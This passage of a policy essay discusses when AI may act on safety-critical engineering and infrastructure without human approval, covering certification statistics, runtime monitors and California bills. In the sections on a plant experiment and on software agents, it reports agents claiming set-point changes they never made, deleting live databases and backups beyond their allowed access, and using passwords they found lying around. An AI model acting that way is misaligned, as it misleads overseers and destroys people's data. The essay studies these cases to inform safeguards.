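Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made a similar argument about flight software in 1993. Under aviation rules, a catastrophic failure should happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies of the software running day and night. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several versions and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that the versions fail independently would take an equally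 impractical amount of testing.

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993 by asking how well a clean record predicts future performance. If someone starts with no real idea of a system's failure rate, and the system then runs for some time without failing, it has only about a 50 percent chance of running that long again without a failure. Likewise, after 30,000 safe approvals, a regulator with no other evidence should think it about as likely as not that the next 30,000 will include a dangerous one. To be much more confident, the regulator needs other reasons to trust the system, such as an understanding of how it works.

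Aviation authorities trust conventional software mainly because of how developers specify, write and test it. An AI needs less of a track record if it supplies evidence that a simple program can check, such as whether the forces in a frame balance. No such check exists for much of what a certifier judges, such as whether the manufacturer has thought of every hazard.

### A cheaper test

A regulator could test the AI on about 300 dangerous cases instead of waiting for 30,000 real approvals. Suppose one in 100 products that reach a certifier is dangerous. To keep dangerous approvals below about one in 10,000, the AI must miss no more than one in 100 of the dangerous products. By the same formula, catching all 300 test cases would be enough to show this.

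This works only if the test cases resemble the dangerous products that manufacturers will submit. Investigators can supply files from past accidents, but an AI may have read about those accidents in training. Engineers can plant new errors, but they will tend to plant the kinds they already know about. Before 2018, few would have thought to include a file that omitted a change to MCAS. The one-in-100 figure could also rise if manufacturers took less care because they trusted the AI to catch their mistakes. The regulator would also have to try the AI on safe products, because an AI that rejected everything would pass this test.

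### Nobody tested the human certifiers

Supporters of AI certification can object that no human certifier has ever passed a test like this. Regulators appoint people based on qualifications, experience and interviews, and, like building departments, they rarely measure what those people miss. On this view, it is unfair to make an AI prove a rate of one in 10,000 when human certifiers don't have to prove any rate at all.

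The objection is right that an AI replacing a person should have to beat that person. Suppose a human certifier misses 20 percent of serious errors. A regulator could test an AI on 14 planted errors in a week. If the AI caught all 14, that would be evidence, at 95 percent confidence, that it misses fewer than the human, because an AI that missed 20 percent would catch all 14 only about 4 percent of the time (0.8¹⁴).

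But there is reason to ask for more than this, because if every notified body used the same AI, one blind spot could affect every product of a certain kind in Europe at once. A careless assessor who handles 50 products a year can do only limited damage before a colleague notices. Human assessors share blind spots too, but they differ in training and experience, and they sometimes argue with each other.

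The human record is also better than the lack of tests suggests. Airliners have become extremely safe under a system in which people certify them. This shows that the system as a whole works, but not how much of the credit belongs to the certifiers, since manufacturers, pilots and accident investigators also contribute. Replacing human certifiers with AI would change part of that system in a way that nobody has tried.

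A regulator could collect the missing evidence while leaving the decision to humans. An AI could record its verdict on every application before the human assessor decides, and that verdict would not affect the certificate. Independent experts would then investigate every disagreement and a random sample of the cases where the two agreed. The regulator would learn how often the AI was wrong and, for the first time, how often its own assessors were wrong.

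## Which physical actions should wait for a human?

A regulator can withdraw a bad certificate and an engineer can correct a drawing, but some physical actions leave nothing to correct. Others are easy to undo. Four questions help to place an action between these extremes:

- Can anyone restore the earlier state?
- How long would that take?
- How much would it cost?
- Who might get hurt in the meantime?

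The last question can outweigh the others. An electrician can fully restore power after a two-minute cut, but the cut may still kill a patient whose ventilator has no battery.

| Action | Restoring the earlier state | Who might get hurt first | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demolishing a building | Impossible; a replacement takes months or years | Workers and neighbours | Irreversible |
| Blasting | Impossible, and nobody can stop a charge once it fires | Anyone still in the blast area | Irreversible |
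| Cutting a structural member | Welders can splice in a new piece within days if props hold the load | Everyone underneath, within seconds, if nothing holds it | Irreversible unless propped |
| Venting a pressure vessel | Operators can refill the vessel but can't recover the gas | People downwind, if the gas is toxic or flammable | Depends on the contents |
| Opening a circuit breaker | Usually seconds or minutes | People who depend on the supply | Usually reversible |
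| Changing a set point, the target value that a controller maintains | Minutes to hours | Usually nobody, unless the process first passes a safe limit | Usually reversible |

These grades assume typical conditions. Opening the inlet valve of a half-full tank is harmless, but at 96 percent full the tank may overflow. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) wrote 15 pairs of cases like this, in which the command stayed the same and only the state of the plant made it safe or unsafe, and gave them to four language models. With only the command, no model could reliably tell the two cases apart, and one allowed everything while another refused everything. When the models also had the rules and the plant's readings, the best got 13 pairs right and the worst got none.

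The models were small, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. But the result without readings would hold for any model or person, because the two commands are identically worded. An approver who sees only a pop-up with a request to open the valve has to guess. The request should come with live readings, preferably from a source other than the AI that made it.

### What is waiting worth?

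Economists developed a general argument for delay while studying wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that leaving land undeveloped has an extra value, called quasi-option value, if development is irreversible and people may later learn how much the land is worth to them. According to the OECD, this value depends on the outcome being uncertain, the action being irreversible, and waiting bringing new information.

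Suppose an owner wants to remove an old brick wall to enlarge a shop. There is a 90 percent chance that the wall supports only itself, in which case removing it is worth $100,000. There is a 10 percent chance that it holds up the floor above, in which case removing it causes a collapse that costs $600,000.

- **Remove it now:** 0.9 × $100,000 − 0.1 × $600,000 = $30,000.
- **Survey it first:** If the survey always gives the right answer, the owner removes the wall only when that is safe, which is worth 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000 before the cost of waiting.

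Removing the wall at once is a good bet on average, but the information from waiting is worth another $60,000, which is the quasi-option value. If the survey and the delay cost $20,000, the owner still gains $40,000 by waiting. Investment economists more often use this net figure, from the work of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two measures relate.

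The delay is useful only if someone does the survey and the approver looks at it before signing. Otherwise, the owner has waited without learning anything.

The same reasoning gives a rule for when to require human approval:

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, L is the loss she would prevent, and C is the cost of the delay, including her time. For the wall, p is 0.1, d is 1 and L is $600,000, so their product is the same $60,000.

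For a larger job, p might be 1 percent, d 0.5 and L $10 million. Waiting for approval is then worthwhile if the delay costs up to 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 million = $50,000. If a demolition crew costs $10,000 for half a day, the contractor should let it stand idle for that long while someone checks the plan. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a possible death can make L this large even when the structure is small.

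| Change to the example | Delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| The reviewer has 12 minutes and catches 8% of mistakes | $8,000 |
| The AI is wrong only once in 10,000 actions | $500 |
| Workers can undo the mistake for $20,000 | $100 |

The rule accounts for irreversibility through L, because the loss from a reversible mistake is mostly the time and money needed to undo it. The rule also implies that the case for human approval weakens as AI improves, even for demolition.

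In practice p is hard to know. If it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percent, approval in the original example is worth between $5,000 and $250,000 of delay, a range that may be too wide to show whether to wait. A contractor applying the rule may also have the wrong incentives, because it pays for the idle crew while the neighbours may suffer much of the loss if a wall falls on them. This is a good reason for a public authority, rather than the contractor, to decide which actions need approval.

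### Closing a gas valve in an earthquake

For protective actions, the rule can give the opposite answer. Consider a valve that shuts off an apartment building's gas when it senses strong shaking. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the pipes are intact and the closure is unnecessary. An unnecessary closure costs the owner $5,000 to have the system inspected and the appliances relit. If a human had to approve each closure and caught half of the unnecessary ones, approval would save 0.95 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,375 on average.

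But finding and consulting that person might take ten minutes. The chance that a pipe has broken is 5 percent, and if one has, ten minutes of leaking gas might add 20 percentage points to the chance of a $10 million fire. The expected cost of the delay is therefore 0.05 × 0.2 × $10 million = $100,000, about 42 times what approval would save. The valve should close automatically, even though 19 out of 20 closures will be unnecessary.

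Reopening the valve is different because, if nobody has checked the pipes, there is still a 5 percent chance that gas will flow into a broken one. Even if only one such leak in five causes the $10 million fire, the expected loss is $100,000, and a leak test can prevent nearly all of it. Waiting means perhaps a day or two without hot water. So the valve should close automatically, and a qualified person should reopen it. A rule requiring approval for every movement of a gas valve would wrongly delay closing it, and a carelessly drafted rule can unintentionally cover automatic shut-off valves and the reclosers that restore power after a brief fault.

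### Reactors and fighter jets

Nuclear plants have long had protection systems that shut the reactor down without waiting for a human when readings such as power or pressure move outside set limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* compares this shutdown, called a trip, to braking when a tree appears in front of a car.

Operators also get a grace period after something goes wrong. Under ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for British nuclear inspectors, safety systems should keep a plant within its limits for approximately 30 minutes without operators' help. According to a GlobalSpec summary, a US standard sets minimum response times that designers use to decide whether they may leave an action to an operator or must automate it. NRC's *Item B-17* records that American regulators took up the question in 1978 because existing plants relied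 on operators to respond to certain events.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania a year later showed why the early minutes are dangerous. Emergency cooling started automatically, but operators had the authority to intervene before they had an accurate picture of the plant. They misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut the flow back, and part of the core melted.

Pilots may have only seconds to prevent a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up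 less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the rate it had been falling, the F-16 would have dropped 3,000 feet in about three seconds.

Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The automatic system designed to prevent these crashes has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Before the air force installed it widely, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the failure rate is at most about one in 560, with 95 percent confidence.

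Reactor trips and Auto GCAS are a strong argument against requiring human approval for every automatic action. But they follow fixed rules that engineers can test in advance, so they do much less to justify letting a language model take such actions.

### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

Security agencies have recommended a similar limit on AI in plants and grids. On December 3, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent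 plausible but false data.

They also advised operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to make sure any process using AI can go back to conventional automation or manual control. They said operators should set thresholds for switching back, for example when the AI's performance falls below a safe level. The guidance is voluntary, and it leaves each operator to work out which decisions are critical.

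The agencies focused on machine learning and language models, so their advice isn't an argument against reactor trips. They recommend conventional automation as one of the fallbacks. Manual control is a more doubtful fallback for fast processes. The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant without it. An operator may then have to take over during an emergency after two years without running the plant by hand.

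The agencies also prefer systems that send data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI standing access to the network. The AI can then recommend opening a valve, but a person has to open it. This recommendation is easier to enforce because it doesn't rely on the AI to follow a rule.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Where an AI needs to control equipment, engineers can limit it without asking a person to approve each command. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks what the main controller is about to do, and a simpler backup takes over if the action would be unsafe. The main controller can be an AI or a human. In Auto GCAS, for example, it is a human pilot.

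An early version, the Simplex architecture, pairs a high-performance controller with a verified backup, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. In a related arrangement, the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design, according to *Certified Control* (2021).

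A crane example shows what the monitor has to calculate. An AI is moving a load at 2 metres per second towards a scaffold with people on it. The brakes can slow the load by 0.5 metres per second every second.

1. **Braking distance:** v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the braking rate, gives 2² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 4 metres.
2. **Reaction distance:** If the brakes take half a second to engage, the load travels another metre.
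3. **Limit:** The monitor must start braking when the load is 5 metres away.

A collision is already unavoidable when the load is 4 metres away, so a monitor has to check whether the crane can still stop, not just whether the load has hit something. Hobbs and colleagues make the same distinction with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall.

The monitor doesn't depend on why the AI chose that path, so engineers can verify the monitor without understanding the AI. They also don't have to verify it again when a developer updates the AI. Hobbs and colleagues nonetheless regard runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system, not as a reason to install a controller that nobody trusts.

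The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If wet brakes slow the load at half the expected rate, it needs 9 metres to stop, so the 5-metre limit is too short. A monitor also covers only the hazards that somebody thought to include. A crane could put down every load gently and still stack so many on one floor that the floor collapses.

### Trying it on a working plant

AI agents that respond to plant faults rarely include explicit checks of their actions against interlocks and operating limits, according to *From Detection to Action* (2026). In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) included such checks when they tested language-model agents on a real plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. They let the agents change set points to make the chamber warmer or slightly more humid.

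Every command went through a fixed safety layer, which checked whether the agent was allowed to change that set point, whether the new value was within range, whether a person had recently changed anything, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one. Over 14 runs the layer refused 25 of 61 commands, and the agents still reached the target range in 12 runs. Fifteen refusals were for set points that were off limits in that run, and the other ten were for commands that exceeded limits on how far a value could move.

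The researchers hadn't told the agents which set point they could change or by how much, so the agents had to learn the limits from the refusals. The refusals therefore don't show that 41 percent of the commands were dangerous.

It is more worrying that agents in at least four runs reported changes they hadn't made. One agent issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes in that time, four of them with readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. It twice saw that the set point hadn't moved and attributed the difference to the plant. A supervisor who relied on these reports would have been misinformed about the plant's state, so approvers need the safety layer's own log.

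The experiment is good evidence that simple limits can replace human approval for set points on a low-hazard plant, where the next command can usually correct a mistake. It provides little evidence about blasting, because a monitor needs a safe action to fall back on, such as stopping the crane, and there is none once the charge has gone off.

### Permits, locks and hold points

Industries that do irreversible work mostly check before they act. The oldest checks need no AI and work much the same way whether a person or a machine is about to act.

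A **permit to work** is a written authorisation for a specific job at a specific place and time. It lists the hazards and precautions, and the person responsible for the area signs it. A permit to cut a beam might require an engineer to confirm that props are carrying the load. A permit to vent a vessel might require someone to check the wind direction and clear the area downwind.

**Isolation and locking** physically prevent equipment from starting. Before climbing into a mixer, a worker switches off its power and puts a personal padlock on the switch. Under US workplace rules, normally only the worker who attached the lock may remove it.

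At a **hold point**, work stops until a named person has inspected it. Building inspectors use hold points for reinforcing bars, which nobody can see once the concrete is in place. Under US nuclear rules, work may not continue past a hold point without the consent of a designated representative.

A **two-person rule** requires two qualified people to agree or act together, as the US military does with nuclear weapons. An AI with the power to refuse could be a useful additional check, because its refusal can delay an action but can't start one.

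Permits can fail when the information in them doesn't reach the right person. In July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The job had a permit, but the night crew didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump when another pump stopped. Leaking fuel exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people.

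AI could help with this weakness by comparing all open permits and flagging any two that affect the same pump. But a personal lock on the pump, with the key in the fitter's pocket, would have stopped the night crew regardless of what they knew.

### What software agents have destroyed

The closest evidence on whether AI agents respect such limits comes from agents that deleted data in 2025 and 2026. These incidents were digital, so they show how agents can go wrong but not how often an agent would damage a building. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three of them.

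| Incident | What the agent did | How the data came back |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, then wrongly told the user that nobody could restore it | The platform's own rollback |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deleted a live database and its automatic backups while working from an outdated record of the system | A copy that Amazon's support staff held |
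| PocketOS, April 2026 | Found a powerful access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a live database and the backups stored with it | The hosting provider's own backups |

In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data was recovered from a copy the agent couldn't reach. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. The access token had been left unsecured.

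Kaya and colleagues also tested what agents do when they find such a key. They gave small models limited access to databases and left an administrator's password where the models might find it. One model saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. Larger models may behave better, but Anthropic reported in 2026 that even its Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals.

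Human supervision would often have been too slow to prevent the harm. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged case in which an agent deleted about 466 files a second, so a user who took ten seconds to react would have lost more than 4,600. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 207 incidents and exploits, found that 39 percent involved deletion. Its 2026 analysis concluded that neither users nor agents could reliably prevent the harm or recover from it.

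After the PocketOS incident, the hosting provider began delaying deletions so that people have time to cancel them. A contractor can provide the same safeguard only by delaying the start of the work, because demolishing a wall can't be undone. Digital work can't always be recovered either. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of a Swedish television show. The backup system had failed, so editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Both could be at fault, since somebody had to give the agent access to the only copy.

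*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses. In 336 of them a generative AI system took the action, and 81 of those involved real harm. Of all 487 records, 92 describe failures with no attacker, so protecting agents from hackers won't prevent every accident. The registry can't show how often agents fail, because people don't report the times agents work properly. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents.

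Only 44 of the records concern physical machines that act autonomously, and none of them used generative AI. Forty-three of the 44 involved real harm, compared with about a third of all the generative AI records. This doesn't show that physical machines are more dangerous, because many of the generative AI records are researchers' demonstrations, while a machine on a road or in a factory tends to make the news only after it has hurt someone or broken something.

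## How is a rule reserving decisions for humans drafted?

The rule "AI may not approve safety-critical engineering" is hard to apply because it leaves open whether a spreadsheet counts as AI, whether choosing a beam size counts as approving it, and whether an engineer who clicks an approval button 200 times a day has really approved anything. A drafter who gets any of these points wrong can ban a useful safety device or permit what the rule was meant to prevent.

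### The parts of a rule

A complete rule has about ten parts. California's SB 1011, a bill on automation in electricity and gas utilities, had most of them when state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2026. The table draws on the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026) and the analysis in the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026).

| Part | SB 1011 as introduced |
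|---|---|
| Covered systems | Software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgement, but not calculators, databases or spam filters |
| Covered decisions | Switching circuits, changing valves or pressures, ranking gas leaks, and changing records that engineers rely on |
| Forbidden act | Executing actions or updating records independently |
| Who may decide | A human, who must be a licensed engineer for any "engineering decision" |
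| Review | A human reviews and approves each outcome |
| Exceptions | Office and security software, but not automatic safety equipment |
| Records | A log of every action the system takes |
| Reporting | Certain incidents within 24 hours, and their causes within 30 days |
| Penalties | Enforcement by the state utilities commission, with some violations a crime |
| Expiry | No end date in the digest, but an 18-month staged trial before full use |

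A definition that relies on another law can cover less than it seems to. The bill defined an engineering decision as one that a licensed engineer must make or review. Staff at California's Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (2026) thought this broadly matched the common understanding of the term. But the state's licensing law largely exempts a public utility's own engineering, apart from civil engineering. A utility's electrical engineer may need no licence to change the protection settings at a substation, so the change might not have counted as an engineering decision.

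An exception can also be too broad. AB 2287, another 2026 California bill, would have protected contractors from discipline under one section of the law if they used "technologies, tools, and equipment" in construction work. Every contractor uses tools, so read literally, the bill would have exempted everyone from the section. The engineers' board opposed the bill unless its author amended it. The board's staff pointed out that the board regulates what people do, whichever tools they use.

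A rule needs to define what counts as a single violation as well as set the fine for it. According to papers for the May meeting of the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (2026), the board can impose an administrative fine of up to $5,000 per violation. If a firm skips a four-hour review on each of 200 designs and an engineer's time costs $150 an hour, the firm saves $120,000. If the board treats the whole scheme as one violation, the fine is at most $5,000, a small fraction of those savings. If it counts each approval as a violation, the fine could reach $1 million.

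The board can also take away a licence, but slowly. In the ten months to April 2026, its disciplinary cases took an average of 829 days from the start of the investigation until the decision took effect. A firm could approve many buildings in that time, so a rule for urgent dangers also needs a way to stop the work while the case continues.

### "Sole", "independently" and "approves"

The wording of the prohibition determines how much a human has to do. McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act, which California lawmakers passed in 2026, would stop employers from using an AI system as the "sole determination" for firing or disciplining someone, according to California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). On its own, "sole" would be a weak restriction, because a manager could add one remark about punctuality and say the AI's verdict was no longer the only basis.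 The bill partly addresses this by requiring a human to review and corroborate the decision if the AI was the main evaluator.

According to an analysis of *SB 1248*, a bill about state services, the bill bans adverse decisions based solely on automated output. It reserves refusals for humans because a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant. In building safety, a wrongful approval is usually more dangerous than a wrongful refusal, so a drafter would let software raise objections but not grant approval.

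Vermont's lawmakers tried several wordings in a mental health bill that both chambers passed in 2026. Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) contains three successive texts:

- **The first text** barred professionals from using AI to make therapeutic decisions, interact directly with clients, generate treatment plans or detect emotions. A therapist could not have asked AI for a first draft of a plan, even if she meant to rewrite it.
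- **The second text** barred AI only from doing such things "independently". This allowed drafts, but the bill didn't define the word. If a therapist glances at a plan for ten seconds and accepts it, people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI produced it independently.
- **The final text** moved "independently" to the statement of purpose. The working rule lets a professional use AI tools if she "reviews and approves" the services.

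The final wording, unlike "independently", makes clear that a person has to act. But it doesn't define a review, so the therapist who spends ten seconds on a plan can still argue that she complied.

For the beam in the Seattle apartment building, the first wording would stop the AI from choosing the beam at all, the second would leave the AI's role unclear, and the third would let it choose the beam if an engineer approved the choice. An engineering rule can allow more drafting by AI than a therapy rule can, because a beam on a drawing harms nobody until someone builds it, while a chatbot can harm a client during the conversation, before any professional reviews it.

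### SB 833's exception for disruption

McNerney's first attempt at a rule for infrastructure was SB 833, which the California Senate passed 37 to 0 in 2025. It covered state agencies that operate or oversee critical infrastructure, such as roads, dams and power systems. The version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) required a human to monitor the AI in real time and approve any plan or action before the AI carried it out.

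The one exception was that an agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead if its own oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive". Some exception of this kind is necessary. For example, California's transport department has tested AI that adjusts traffic signals to the flow of cars, and it would be impractical for a person to approve every signal change.

But disruption is the wrong test, because a disruptive review can still prevent more harm than the delay causes. The agency also had a reason to find approval disruptive, since the exception would save it work. The main outside check was a summary of the agency's yearly assessment, which went to the state's technology department but which the public had no right to see.

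A single word can determine whether a rule sets a deadline. An earlier version of California's SB 833 required agencies to set up human oversight "on or after" July 1, 2026, so an agency that waited until 2040 would arguably have complied. The later text in AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025) reads "on or before".

Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, supported the bill, arguing that nobody can rely on trial and error with critical infrastructure. Industry opponents, led by the trade group TechNet, mainly objected to a duty to report incidents, which they feared would give the state confidential information. McNerney agreed to remove that duty, which met their main objection but also removed the best source of evidence about whether the oversight worked. The bill then stalled in the Assembly.

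### SB 1011 in February: valves and reclosers

SB 1011 covered utilities instead of state agencies and was much stricter. As introduced, it required a human to approve every output of a high-risk system.

The energy committee's analyst found that the bill's definition would cover a lot of equipment that contains no AI. One example was the automatic recloser, which cuts the power when it detects a fault on a line and restores it if the fault clears. The definition also covered automatic gas shut-off valves, wildfire models, and the control systems that utilities use to monitor and operate the grid. The bill did not make clear whether equipment already in service had to go through the 18-month trial. On a strict reading, a valve that had protected a neighbourhood for years would have needed someone's approval for every closure.

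The California Municipal Utilities Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems. It pointed out that the bill exempted spam filters but not reclosers. The association was largely right about this version, and the committee proposed replacing most of it.

The unions that sponsored the bill also had a good argument: the California Federation of Labor Unions warned that small errors in maps, records or control recommendations could lead to serious accidents. If an AI wrongly moves a gas main three feet on a utility's map, no alarm sounds, but a crew may dig into the pipe a year later. Requiring approval for changes to safety records would address this risk without delaying the operation of any valve. The unions also wanted to protect jobs, and the bill required 180 days' notice before new automation changed people's work.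 Combining the two aims brought in supporters but made the safety case easier to question.

The bill gave utilities 24 hours to report certain incidents, but existing California rules already require them to report the most serious ones within two hours during working time, or four hours outside it. A drafter who adds a slower deadline must state that the faster one still applies.

### The April version: four tests for a reviewer

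The energy committee approved the bill 13 to 3 on April 13, after McNerney agreed to extensive amendments. The amended bill covered "artificial intelligence models" and required the utilities commission to write the detailed standards by January 1, 2028. It also defined an adequate review, which neither SB 833 nor the Vermont bill had done. *SB 1011* (Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, 2026) lists four tests that every reviewer had to meet. The table adds the evidence an inspector could look for and ways an employer might evade each test.

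| The reviewer must | Possible evidence | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Have relevant expertise | Qualifications and past work | Appoint an engineer from the wrong field |
| Have enough information, time and data to evaluate the output | Time logs and the files she opened | Leave files open without reading them |
| Be free to reject, change or postpone the AI's proposal without suffering for it | What happened to people who refused | Punish refusals later as "low productivity" |
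| Face no workflow, target or pressure that makes rejection impractical | Quotas, deadlines and refusal rates | Make the quota an unwritten expectation |

A utility also had to show that it employed enough reviewers, so that approval was not "rendered nominal by understaffing". This put part of the duty on the employer, which controls the workload, whereas licensing rules mostly put the duty on the engineer, who may have little say over how many designs she has to review.

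These tests rule out much nominal approval, but they describe only the conditions for a good review and don't measure whether the reviewer finds errors. An expert with enough time and a supportive manager can still overlook a beam spacing that the AI misread.

The amendments did not satisfy business groups. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the new definition of AI was still so broad that it would probably cover decades-old control systems. The definition covered any machine-based system that can "infer" from its input how to generate outputs. A valve that closes at a set pressure probably doesn't meet this definition, but a program that estimates where a power line has failed might. The same analysis reports early signs that AI tools are reducing the number of wildfires started by utility equipment, so delaying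 these tools could also lead to deaths.

Publicly owned utilities in Southern California complained more narrowly that they would have had to adopt an AI policy even if they used no AI.

### The May version: general wording

The Senate replaced the four tests on May 18, as the marked text in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) shows. Under the new clause, the commission had to set requirements for human review of any AI use that "is high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact". The bill defined none of these terms. Utilities still had to employ enough staff for "meaningful" review, but the commission would decide what counted as meaningful.

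The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011* (2026) explains that the change gave the commission more flexibility and reduced the state's costs. The committee still expected the commission to spend up to several hundred thousand dollars a year, which utility customers would pay. That is less than ten cents for each of the more than ten million accounts served by California's large private utilities, so the commission's costs were a weak reason to drop the tests. The utilities' own costs would have been higher than the commission's, since they would have had to employ the reviewers.

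A better reason is that the commission could have adopted the same four tests, varied them for different equipment and revised them without a new law. But it could have adopted much weaker tests, and opponents doubted that it had the expertise to regulate AI. A legislature can limit this risk by putting a short minimum standard in the statute and leaving the details to the regulator. The four tests came to about a hundred words, so they would have worked as that minimum.

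The full Senate never voted on the bill. According to LegiScan, it went to the inactive file on May 28, one day before the deadline for the Senate to pass its own bills. It had passed all three committees comfortably. By then the state engineers' board was listed as an opponent, although in March it had decided only to watch the bill. The floor analysis doesn't give the board's reason.

### Statute, board rule, contract, procedure or usage policy

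A legislature can reserve a decision for humans, but so can a client in a contract or an engineering firm in its own procedures. AI suppliers also restrict how customers may use their products.

| Instrument | Who must follow it | Main sanction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone it covers | Fines, court orders or criminal charges | Slow to change |
| Licensing board rule | Licensed engineers | Loss of licence | Hardly reaches software companies |
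| Contract clause | The parties to the contract | Damages or withheld payment | Neighbours and tenants usually can't enforce it |
| Company procedure | Employees | Discipline by the employer | Managers can waive it when a deadline is close |
| AI supplier's usage policy | The supplier's customers | Loss of access | The supplier rarely sees how customers use the output |

A contract can be the most precise of these. The developer of the apartment building could name the engineer who must review the frame, require her to estimate the main beam sizes before she sees the AI's, and withhold payment until she submits her estimates. A statute could hardly include that much detail for every project. But the developer also wants the building finished, and may agree to drop the requirement when the project runs late.

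AI suppliers' usage policies cover only some engineering work. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. The listed areas included critical infrastructure and the safety components of products, but not building design. The policies also prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. This second rule would probably cover a website that sold AI-generated structural drawings to homeowners.

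Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review AI output in certain high-risk fields, such as law, health care and insurance, before anyone finalised it. Engineering wasn't one of these fields. The requirement applied to services for consumers and not to dealings between businesses, so it would not have covered an engineering firm's internal use even if engineering had been listed.

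Both companies can revise these terms whenever they like, and neither set of terms defined an adequate review. Customers can also avoid the terms by switching to a model they can download and run on their own computers. Usage policies are therefore useful as a second barrier, but a city shouldn't rely on them to keep unreviewed designs out of its buildings.

### A model clause and four cases

The following clause is an illustration, not a quotation from any law:

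> *An automated system may not make or carry out a safety-critical engineering decision unless a qualified person has first reviewed and approved it.*

It looks reasonable, but it gives a good answer in none of these four cases.

The clause should reserve the act of approval for humans and expressly allow AI to draft and calculate. A clause that reserves all "decisions" could prohibit work that should be lawful. For example, if an AI sizes a beam and an engineer approves and seals the design, the design should be lawful. But choosing a size is arguably a decision, and if so, the AI broke the rule as soon as it produced the draft.

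The clause bans software from issuing permits for rooftop solar panels, although projects approved by the permitting software SolarAPP+ have failed inspection no more often than others. An exception could cover simple projects if the software applies fixed rules and a person inspects the finished work.

A rule that reserves safety-critical decisions for humans would make an automatic gas shutoff valve wait for a person during an earthquake, which is dangerous. Reserving only irreversible actions for humans would let the valve close on its own, but a fire sprinkler would still have to wait because water damage to a library can't be undone. The rule therefore needs a separate exception for protective actions, which shouldn't automatically extend to turning the gas back on. Reclosers complicate this because they are designed to restore power automatically. An engineer can approve the conditions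 for automatic restoration in advance and rule it out on days when a spark might start a wildfire.

A clause requiring a qualified person to review each design technically allows an engineer to approve 200 AI designs in an eight-hour day, spending 2.4 minutes on each. The four tests from the April version of SB 1011 would help, but people could disagree about what counts as "enough time". A fixed minimum, such as one hour per design, would be easy to enforce but too long for a garden shed and too short for a hospital. Testing reviewers with planted errors at their normal workload avoids having to specify a review time, because the employer can set any pace at which they still find the errors.

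With these repairs, the illustrative clause becomes:

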